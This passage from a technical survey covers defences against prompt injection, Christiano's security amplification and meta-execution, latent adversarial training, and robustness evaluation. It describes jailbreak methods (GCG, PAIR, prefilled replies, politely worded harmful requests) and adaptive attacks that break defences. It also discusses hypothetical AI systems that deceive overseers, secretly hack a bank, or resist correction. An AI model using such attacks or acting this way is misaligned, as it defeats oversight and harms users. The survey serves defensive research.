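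Each experiment used one fixed attack text, which would normally be weak evidence of security. Here the absence of successful attacks follows mostly from the design, because the privileged model never receives the text, so rewording it would make no difference. The developer still has to choose fields that can't carry a message. A whole number with no upper limit or a long list of small numbers could encode a sentence. The researchers keep lists short for this reason, and otherwise rely on the privileged model not to decode numbers into instructions.

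A restricted type of data can also allow a very large number of messages. The bug-fixing agent can receive 52 types of bug, three levels of difficulty and eight roles for each suspicious place. In a project with 1,000 files of 500 lines each, there are about 125 million ways to choose a file and the lines where a suspicious place starts and ends. The quarantined model could therefore send more than 150 billion different messages about one place. Testing them all would be impractical, although searching them would still be far easier than searching all possible bug reports.

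Some of those messages could be harmful even though none contains an instruction. An attacker could make the quarantined model report that a working security check caused the bug, and the privileged model might weaken the check while trying to repair it. The attacker could also use the scheduling agent to store an instruction in the meeting description, where another agent might read it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, which they consider a separate problem from prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is that a restricted agent's output shouldn't be able to manipulate what agents do later.

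Developers also have to design the fields separately for each kind of task. Designing them for the bug-fixing agent took considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs. Jacob and colleagues suggest that future work could automate the design process.

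## Splitting a task into questions small enough to check

Jacob and colleagues had to design new message formats for each agent they built. Christiano had already proposed a more general method, which he developed from 2016 on. It would split almost any task into questions so small that a developer could test the answers to all of them in advance.

He wanted to protect the overseer, the person or model whose judgments guide a system's training. An overseer who reads arbitrary text may eventually meet a threat, a trick or a misleading argument that corrupts their judgment. This can happen even if nobody plants such text deliberately, because a system that searches hard for outputs the overseer will approve of is likely to find some that win approval for bad reasons. A model trained to imitate the overseer will probably make the same mistakes.

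### Why extra copies don't stop an attack

Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the person it is talking to, which includes being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes the agent stop cooperating.

An agent can also misbehave by chance, and having several copies vote reduces that risk. If each of three copies has a one in a million chance of misbehaving on any given day, a majority will misbehave on about three days in a trillion, provided the failures are independent. Failures caused by an attack are not independent, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt every other copy that reads it.

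Security amplification is the problem of combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than a single copy. Christiano wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding a successful attack. If each round doubled it, twenty rounds would make it about a million times harder. Ever larger groups would soon take too much compute to run, so after each round developers would train a single model to imitate the group, then build the next group from copies of that model. This cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification.

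The process would remove only the weaknesses that came from the original human overseer. Training each new model could add others, so developers would still need adversarial training or another safeguard against them.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's method for splitting tasks is called meta-execution. Each agent sees only a short message, which can contain pointers to other messages or to other agents. The pointers work much like the named variables in a dual LLM design, since an agent can pass one on without reading what it refers to. An agent can do four things:

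1. Open a pointer and read the message behind it.
2. Start a new agent.
3. Send an agent a question and read the reply.
4. Give its own answer and stop.

Each message an agent reads or sends uses part of a fixed budget, which it has to share with the agents it questions. If the budget runs out, the agent must answer immediately.

Suppose an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, an agent interpreting a sentence that contains the phrase sees only "the sentence with list of words [x]". Other agents each look at one word and answer questions about it, so no agent reads the three words in a row. Together they build a meaning such as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]", where [y] points to "does not satisfy the property [z]", and so on.

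The phrase could still turn up by accident in a message that one agent writes to another. To exploit this, an attacker would have to find an input that leads the agents to write the phrase themselves, and the agents can make this harder by varying their wording at random. Christiano thought the method would work only if the dangerous phrase was unusual. If an agent fails on a phrase as common as "one more", it isn't secure enough to start with.

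### When the pieces are simple enough

The argument for security amplification depends on a comparison between two levels of complexity. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent, and let $k_0$ be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split any further. Christiano needs

$$k_A>k_0.$$

If this holds, the agents can keep splitting a question until every piece is simpler than $k_A$. By definition, no attack is that simple, so every piece is safe. If it doesn't, some of the smallest questions may contain attacks, and splitting can't remove them.

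To define complexity, Christiano imagined picking questions at random by a mixture of sensible methods. If he would pick question $Q$ with probability $\mu(Q)$, its complexity is

$$k(Q)=-\log_2\mu(Q).$$

A question that he would pick once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half of the time, he would pick a random question and then choose one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If each question leads to $N$ smaller ones, the probability of picking a particular smaller question $Q'$ is at least

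$$\mu(Q')\ge\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\mu(Q_i),$$

where the $Q_i$ are all the questions that lead to $Q'$. "When did this happen?", for example, could come up while someone is working out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu.

Suppose $N$ is 16, and 1,024 questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, all lead to $Q'$. By the formula, the complexity of $Q'$ is then at most 35 bits. If only one question led to $Q'$, the limit would be 45 bits, so $Q'$ might be no simpler than the original. Splitting is therefore sure to help only if the smaller question leaves out enough information about the larger one. With 16 pieces, it has to leave out about five bits, which means that someone who saw only the smaller question could guess the larger one at most about one time in 32.

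Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and hoped someone would find a better one. He also had no proof that agents could always split a complex question into simpler ones, or that a group of corrigible agents would itself be corrigible.

### Between $10^8$ and $10^{30}$ inputs

Christiano estimated how complex an attack on a careful person would have to be by considering how many questions a team could test. He calculated that one person who spends 30 seconds on each question can try about 200,000 in a year, and ten people can try two million. He guessed that even a little effort to choose suspicious questions would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A year's work by ten people would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random questions.

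He therefore felt fairly safe assuming that a set of $10^8$ questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. These are guesses about a thoughtful, well-briefed person, and nobody had run the search.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) treated the two numbers as sizes for the set of inputs an overseer may receive, and estimated how much information each size would allow. The last row adds the time needed to test every input.

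| Form of the input | $10^8$ possible inputs | $10^{30}$ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Time to test them all at 1,000 per second | 28 hours | $3\times10^{19}$ years |

The figures for typical English are higher because ordinary text is predictable. They are based on the assumption, which is probably optimistic, that each word has only about six likely options given the words before it.

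Saunders calls an overseer limited to such a set a low-bandwidth overseer. The limit applies to the original question and to every reply he gets from the agents he consults. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to study an input, and may read as much of it as he can in that time.

A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only a finite number of different inputs, so a developer could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with the resulting table. If the overseer's answers vary, the developer could ask each question several times and store how often each answer occurs. With $10^8$ inputs and 100 bytes per answer, the table would take 10 gigabytes.

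At 30 seconds per question, one person would need about 400 years of 40-hour weeks to fill in such a table for $10^8$ questions. To test 1,000 questions a second, developers would need an automatic judge and a model that imitates the person, and both can make mistakes.

The table also gives a demanding test of the proposal, because anyone who believes that a group of low-bandwidth overseers could do a task must also believe that many copies of a fixed table could do it by passing short messages to one another.

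### Classifying a picture through smaller claims

Recognising a cat in a photograph seems to require looking at the whole photograph. Christiano argued that a low-bandwidth overseer could still do it, and illustrated this with a game suggested by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two debaters who can see the picture disagree about what it shows, and each supports his answer with simpler and simpler claims:

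1. The picture shows a cat.
2. It has pointed ears.
3. Two lines that meet at an angle of about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background.
4. A particular pixel on one of those lines is dark.

The judge can look at a pixel only if the debaters still disagree when they reach that level. If each claim rests on four simpler ones and there are five levels of splitting, there are 1,024 claims at the bottom. The judge has to check only one of them, because at each level the opponent picks the claim he thinks is false. Amplification would go through the same tree from the bottom up, with some agents reading pixels and others combining their answers into edges, ears and finally a cat. It may have to check far more of the tree, because no opponent points out the weakest claim.

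After playing three rounds of the game, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win it quite easily. Three rounds is very little evidence, and cats are an easier case because they have features that people can name. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed the proposal with Christiano, gave the harder example of photographs of two people who look alike. Most people could tell them apart but couldn't say how, so a debater might have no simpler claim to offer.

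In 2018, OpenAI tried a version of the game on handwritten digits from MNIST. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise digits from six random non-black pixels. Two agents that could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. Even this judge wasn't low-bandwidth by Christiano's standard, since there are about $3\times10^{14}$ ways to choose six of the 784 pixels, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 10,000 years.

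In a newer experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells. There are only 58,905 ways to choose those cells, though each cell can have many different contents. The experiment also compares debate with consultancy, in which there is no opposing debater. The 2018 experiment compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so it couldn't separate the benefit of having an opponent from that of having a well-informed agent choose the pixels.

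### Knowledge that works only on the whole

People can use some of their knowledge only when they see a whole problem. A good translator draws on years of experience with complete sentences and can't write most of it down as rules about single words. If each agent sees only a fragment of the problem, the group can't use this knowledge.

Christiano accepted that translations would get worse. After enough rounds, he wrote, the overseer might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He still proposed splitting tasks, since the group could recover the lost ability by learning from outside sources, including human translators, as long as its basic reasoning was good enough to use them. He didn't know whether its reasoning would be good enough, or whether a group built from such limited overseers would stop improving at some point.

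Wei Dai objected that corrigibility might depend on the same sort of knowledge. Helping someone requires working out what an ambiguous request means, what they would object to and when to ask them. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss that a sentence had two meanings. Learning these skills from outside experts would bring back the original problem, because long inputs could corrupt the experts and short ones would leave much of their knowledge unused. Wei Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

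Christiano replied that he meant something narrower by "corrigible". A corrigible system can make mistakes, but it doesn't hide them to stop the user from correcting it. In one of Wei Dai's examples, a user asks an AI system to make money and it secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that he would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that was easy enough to avoid. He needed a small set of reasoning skills that would never work against the user and would become more competent with each round. Wei Dai accepted that he had misunderstood the term but still wanted to know how much such a limited overseer could safely learn.

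The narrower definition makes the overseer's job easier but weakens the resulting guarantee. A developer who wants a system that never does anything disastrous would also have to rule out serious mistakes.

### The risk of falling behind

Even if a group of small overseers can translate, training a model to imitate the group may be harder than training an ordinary translation model. Christiano sketched a method in which agents divide a sentence in two, list the plausible meanings of each half and judge how well each pair of meanings fits together. Wei Dai pointed out that this requires explicit knowledge of linguistics, whereas an ordinary model learns directly from sentences paired with their translations. He thought the method could fail because models might become skilled at translation before they became skilled at linguistics.

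He made the same point about predicting a property of a molecule. A network can learn to do this from measurements, but agents who split the problem into steps might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics. Christiano answered that they wouldn't need to, because they could use any pattern that made good predictions, even one nobody understood. He added that developers would then need a separate argument that the pattern was safe. They would need one because testing every small question doesn't show what an opaque pattern will do on an input nobody has tried.

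Errors are also difficult to correct. When an ordinary network gives a wrong answer, the gradient gives an adjustment for every parameter. If a huge tree of questions and answers produces a bad translation, it may be hard to find the answer responsible, especially if the overseer misunderstood the grammar. Christiano suggested that the group could keep a record of its past errors and consult it when making decisions.

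### Harm from harmless steps

A group can behave badly even if none of its members has been corrupted. In Christiano's example, an agent deciding what to do asks, "What does the user want?" It receives a description of the user's values, then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the description is only approximate, so the behaviour that fits it best may be something the user would hate, and could include stopping him from correcting the description.

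Christiano recommended asking instead, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is this, what should I do?" An agent that treats its view of the user's values as a guess has a reason to ask the user before doing anything drastic. The overseer would have to tell the two questions apart, and Christiano thought he would need a better theory of corrigibility to do so reliably.

Passing answers between agents carries another risk. Christiano imagined a bad argument that convinces an overseer, convinces him again when he studies a summary of how he evaluated it, and still convinces him when he studies a summary of that second evaluation. More rounds of evaluation, however many, wouldn't make such an argument harder to find. But Christiano couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack.

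One commenter on Saunders's post suggested a hybrid plan in which a group of high-bandwidth overseers designs the low-bandwidth overseer, because unaided people may not be clever enough to design a good one. Another objected that if an input corrupted the group, the design might carry the malicious text to the people checking it. One reply was that a group making $10^{15}$ calls might be safe and still large enough for the job, even if one making $10^{20}$ would probably fail.

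If failures are independent and each call has a $10^{-17}$ chance of failing, the smaller group fails about 1% of the time and the larger group almost always fails. But failures may not be independent, because an attacker chooses the input and a corrupted agent can pass the attack on to other agents.

### Saunders's assessment and what followed

Saunders warned that anyone who confuses high-bandwidth with low-bandwidth oversight may become overconfident in the proposal. High-bandwidth oversight isn't secure, because one corrupted copy can corrupt the others, and the risk grows with the number of copies. It still sounds plausible because it resembles a large group of people working together, and developers could try a version of it with existing technology. Christiano's confidence that the method would keep working for more capable systems applied to the low-bandwidth version. Before using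 it, people would have to work out how to do difficult reasoning, including philosophy, in explicit steps a few words long.

This made Saunders more nervous about whether the approach would work. He still recommended experiments with high-bandwidth overseers, because if people can't split tasks into 15-minute pieces, they certainly can't split them into pieces of a few words. Ought, a research organisation, planned such experiments, and later switched from having people split up the work to having them split up the evaluation of an answer.

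Christiano eventually added a note to his original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own. In a later discussion of how to oversee models during training, another researcher said that a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and that he would rather filter out strange inputs. Someone who searched the alignment forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing mention in three years. A reply compared such schemes to a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents, which might not behave well as a whole.

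Researchers studying debate still split problems into simpler ones, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. It can easily produce a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and an honest opponent may need an impractical amount of computation to find the flaw.

ARC, which Christiano later founded, studies the internals of networks instead. One of its algorithms uses the weights of a simple kind of network to estimate its average output over random inputs. When the weights are chosen at random, the algorithm reaches a given average accuracy with less computation than running the network on a sample of those inputs.

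## Searching the model's internal states instead of its inputs

Many developers can't restrict a model's inputs or split its work into questions small enough to test. They can still make the adversary's job easier by not requiring it to find an actual input. Christiano suggested this in 2018, and researchers have since worked out two versions. In one, the adversary only describes a kind of input on which the model would fail. In the other, it changes the model's internal states directly, even to values that no input could produce.

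### Describing an input instead of writing it

Some inputs that would make a model fail cannot be produced during training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors nobody knew. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those factors would pass every test, because the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. The model could easily recognise the factors, since checking them takes one multiplication.

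The adversary can avoid this problem if it is allowed to answer with a description of an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input and set two conditions. First, the model must still be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description easily enough. Second, if there are descriptions on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on those.

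Hubinger added a way to score the descriptions. Let $\alpha$ be a description and let $C$ mean that the model does something unacceptable. The penalty is

$$P(\alpha)\times P(C\mid\alpha).$$

The first factor is the probability that an input will fit the description once the model is in use. The second is the probability that the model fails on such an input. An overseer estimates both, and the adversary looks for the description that gives the highest product of the two. The table gives invented figures for an assistant that reads emails.

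| Description | Emails that fit | Failures among them | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a bank transfer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Claims to come from the model's developer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a billion | 9 in 10 | About 1 in 1.1 billion |

The adversary would choose the second description. If training then reduced the failure rate on those emails to 1 in 10,000, their penalty would fall to 1 in 100 million, and bank transfers would become the worst case. The last penalty is tiny, but an assistant that reads ten billion emails would on average receive ten with the factors and fail on nine of them. For failures that must not happen even once, the post gives another formula, which uses the probability that a matching input ever appears while the model is in use.

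The penalty can't exceed the model's overall failure rate, because it counts only failures that fit the description. The description "any email" covers all of them, so if the overseer's estimates were perfect, the adversary could always give that description and would have nothing to search for. Because the estimates are imperfect, a narrower description helps by showing the overseer where to look. The penalty is also the adversary's training reward.

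The overseer still has to judge how the model would behave on an input that nobody can write. If the model has no way to recognise the factors of RSA-2048, their presence won't affect what it does. If it can recognise them, the check must be somewhere in its computation, and an overseer with all the model's information might find it. The overseer in this plan is a person working with copies of the model, as in Christiano's amplification. They treat the model as possibly unsafe until they understand enough of its internals to conclude otherwise. Hubinger considered this the most critical requirement, because there has to be a capable model that is also transparent enough to pass. He thought the approach was unlikely to work without good tools for reading a model's internals.

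A developer can use the overseer's estimate to check the model periodically or train the model to lower it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses the term "relaxed adversarial training" only for the second option, which five of the 11 proposals include. Hubinger thought that checks probably have to be part of training to prevent deception, since a model that is already deceptive may hide the evidence. But a model can lower the estimate either by becoming safer or by becoming harder to interpret, and a developer who trains on the estimate can no longer use it as an independent test.

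An older version of the model that the developer already trusts could serve as the overseer. If it can reliably judge the next 1,000 saved versions, the developer can find where the bad behaviour began in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range, and then restart training from just before that point.

### Changing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and doesn't need an overseer that can read the model. A model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must represent internally that it has seen them. If the search can create that internal state, it can trigger the misbehavior without anyone knowing the factors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) adds that the middle layers process abstract features, so a single change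 there might represent many differently worded attacks.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method against failures that developers had not identified. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed it at particular kinds of harmful output. Their version has six steps:

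1. The developer collects prompts, each with a harmful reply and a harmless one.
2. The developer chooses one or more layers and sets a limit on how far the activations in each may move.
3. The program runs a prompt through the model up to the chosen layer.
4. It uses PGD to find a change to the activations, within the limit, that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible.
5. It keeps that change in place and updates the model's parameters to make the harmless reply more likely and the harmful one less likely.
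6. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, or penalises it for drifting from its original answers to them, and then repeats the process with new prompts.

Let $f_\theta$ be the layers below the change and $g_\theta$ the layers above it. For a prompt $x$ with a harmful reply $\tilde y$, the search looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big).$$

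The program then trains the model to give the harmless reply $y$ with $\delta^*$ added. The search for $\delta^*$ lowers the loss on the harmful reply. Casper and colleagues instead raised the loss on the correct output, which requires no examples of harm. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions, the one without a harmful target did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

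### Why the larger space is cheaper to search

In Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each layer represents a 20-token prompt with 81,920 numbers, 4,096 per token. These numbers can vary continuously, so there are far more possible internal states than prompts. Internal states are still easier to search than text, as photographs are, because one backward pass computes which way to change every number to make a failure more likely.

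*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares how much computation two methods need to produce one adversarial example. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes found by GCG, needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. The paper's continuous attack needs ten of each, about 128 times fewer passes in total. Searching in a deeper layer can save more computation, because the layers below it have to run only once. If that layer is halfway up the network, each search step takes roughly half as much computation.

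### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues changed only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. They limited each change to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. They tried two training methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests and mixes in ordinary conversations to keep it useful. CAPO compares the model's replies with those of the original model, so it doesn't need the ordinary conversations.

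A full R2D2 run took 299 times as many passes as a full CAPO run. The paper lists an even lower total for CAT than for CAPO, but that looks like a mistake, because CAT made more than twice as many updates with the same batch size. Each update took 3.2 seconds with CAPO or CAT and 26 minutes with R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

The researchers then attacked the trained models with ordinary text to test whether resistance to altered embeddings also protects against altered words. They tried 40 harmful requests on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On one of these models, Zephyr, the PAIR attack succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral after CAT. None of the three main attacks worked on Phi-3-Mini after CAPO, although zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true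 rate of up to about 7%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the search, because the same training without any attack made Gemma, a Google model, no more robust. A one-step search worked about as well as a ten-step search, though it reduced usefulness slightly more. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models.

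Searching near each prompt doesn't make up for a narrow set of prompts. The training requests were mostly commands, and the researchers noticed that both their own models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands and answer polite questions. For example, the R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story, but would explain how to make a bomb when asked politely. These models had partly learned to recognise commands instead of harmful requests.

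### Results with deeper layers

Casper and colleagues compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. They trained each version with several limits and plotted the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On photographs, latent training gave all the best trade-offs against 18 kinds of attack that the network hadn't trained on. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did.

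For a classifier trained on Redwood's injury data, the advantage over embedding training was only 1.1%. Embedding training already searches a continuous space, so changing a deeper layer added little. Training with these deeper changes removed some hidden triggers (rare input features that switch on bad behaviour) but made others more persistent.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training, embedding training and latent training. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they measured these attack success rates:

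| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (a token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers didn't test embedding training alone on this model, so it's unclear from the table how much the latent part contributed. They did make that comparison on Llama 2, where the combination was the most robust on average.

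They could still break the Llama 3 model by hand, such as by presenting a harmful question as part of a history lesson. But the reported success rates may be too high. The researchers estimated that in some cases, most of the attacks the automated judge counted as successful had actually failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found that judges' mistakes inflate the success rates of many attacks. Differences of a few percentage points in the table therefore mean little.

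On Llama 2, the combined training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. But R2D2 took only about 36 times as many GPU hours as the combined training. A computer can test many candidate suffixes at once, which a count of passes doesn't reflect, and this probably explains much of the gap between the two comparisons.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether latent training removes harmful knowledge or only hides it. They trained models to forget hazardous facts about biology and hacking, then retrained them on two relevant examples, up to 20 times. Models that had undergone latent training regained 59.9% of the test performance they had lost, compared with 74.7% for models that had not, so latent training apparently left most of the knowledge in place.

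*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) warns that latent training needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful. It proposes training on general personality traits instead, and claims similar robustness with a thousandth of the examples. The warning comes from researchers promoting an alternative, and the Llama 3 results show that the loss of usefulness can be small.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation further. It avoids retraining all the parameters and runs the search on a smaller network that keeps only the most important neurons. Its experiments cover classifiers built from language models, but not models that write free text. These studies also lack evidence from large models, since Sheshadri and colleagues used none with more than 10 billion parameters.

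### States that no input can produce

Suppose a layer has two units that compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ from the same number $x$. At least one of them is always zero. A search that changes activations directly can set both to 0.5, and the model then trains on a state no input can produce. Casper and colleagues kept each activation within the range it reached on real inputs, but this limit still allows the impossible state, because each unit can reach 0.5 when the other is zero.

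Searching beyond the states that known inputs produce may cover failures that developers haven't found. Training on states that no input can produce could help if they resemble real ones, but it could also make the model less useful for no benefit by teaching it to refuse in situations that never arise.

The search can also miss real failures. The limit keeps it close to the activations that training prompts produce, and a differently worded attack may produce activations much further away. If the limit were large enough to include every state that an input can produce, a model that behaved well in all the states within it would behave well on every input. But a search that wide could probably force almost any output, especially in the last layers, where the activations nearly determine the next word. This would violate Christiano's first condition, because no model could resist the search.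 A very small limit would violate his second, because the adversary couldn't reach the failures.

The right limit is hard to choose. People can look at a photograph and see whether a change of 8/255 has altered its content, but Casper and colleagues found it hard to say what a given change in activations means. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, varying the limit and other settings. The resulting models ranged from very robust but useless to less robust than the original.

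Researchers also disagree about which layers to change. Casper and colleagues got their best results on Llama 2 from layer 4 of 32, while Sheshadri and colleagues changed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* advises against very late layers. Choosing layers and limits by trial and error takes extra training runs, which the published comparisons of computation leave out. If a developer had to try 20 settings, CAPO's 299-fold reduction in computation would shrink to about 15-fold, assuming R2D2 needed no tuning.

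## Judging whether the trained model is robust

After adversarial training, a developer attacks the model again and usually finds fewer failures. Either the training removed them or the attack has become worse at finding them, and the attack's success rate alone doesn't show which happened. An evaluator should therefore test the attack before trusting that rate.

### Check that the search still works

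Searches such as PGD need a gradient to follow. Gradient masking hides the gradient without removing the model's failures. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an image classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can see whether a tiny change to the image raises the probability of "cat". If the classifier outputs only "airplane", a tiny change leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero, but the classifier still misclassifies the same images as before. The attacker can train a similar model that outputs probabilities, find failures on that model, and try them on the original, where they often work too.

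*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these defences used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. PGD training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported.

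The same paper lists five signs of gradient masking:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one. Extra steps should help, so the longer search is probably getting stuck.
2. An attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, although the second attacker has more information.
3. Success stays below 100% even with no limit on the changes. The attacker could then replace the whole image, so a working search should always succeed.
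4. Random sampling within the limit finds failures that the gradient search missed.
5. Raising the limit on the changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these five signs is good evidence that the attack is faulty, but their absence proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. In one of their tests on photographs, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.4%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 42.6%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

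Researchers also overlook clear signs that a robustness test is faulty. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a defence, published at a top security conference, whose classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images and 100% accurate on a sample of images under its developers' own attack. An attack that improves accuracy is changing the images in the wrong direction, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

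### Use a standard attack, then one built for the defence

AutoAttack is the usual starting point for image classifiers. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks with all their settings fixed, so that a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients.

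An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 in a set of 100, and another succeeds on images 21 to 60. Each alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%.

AutoAttack is not tailored to particular defences, so RobustBench lists two accuracy figures for each model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes these as the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which may come from another attack.

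An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences under such attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

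Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, because searches over text are much less reliable. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. Many developers instead test against a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, retested 12 language-model defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

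Training on known attacks gave no better protection than the other approaches. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded least often against a filter called PIGuard, at 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers together succeeded in every scenario. More than 500 people took part in the contest, so this doesn't show that one person outperforms the search.

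The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which removes one common source of error. They also gave their attackers generous budgets and did not try to measure the resources a successful attack required. The study therefore shows that these defences fail against a determined attacker. They could still stop casual attackers, as the researchers accept for filters.

### Hold out more than individual attacks

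A model may do well on a test because the test resembles its training. The evaluator can look for this by keeping several kinds of material out of training:

| Held out | Weakness that the test can expose |
|---|---|
| Individual attacks | The model recognises only wording it has seen |
| Scenarios | It resists only in the tasks it practised |
| Whole domains, such as coding | It resists only in familiar kinds of work |
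| Attackers | It resists only the habits of one person or program |

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 were strong on the first three rows but weaker on the last, because most of the attacks came from GPT-Red.

Splitting attacks randomly into training and test sets can make a model look more robust than it is if some attacks are near-copies of each other. For example, if half of one contestant's near-identical attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' study went into training and half into the test, the model could score well by memorizing one trick. Grouping attacks by technique or attacker, and assigning each whole group to either training or testing, avoids this.

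A held-out set also loses its value if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes. Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided this on a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They developed their methods on four kinds of input, froze them, and only then ran them on four others. The results were similar on both sets of inputs.

### Plot success against the attacker's budget

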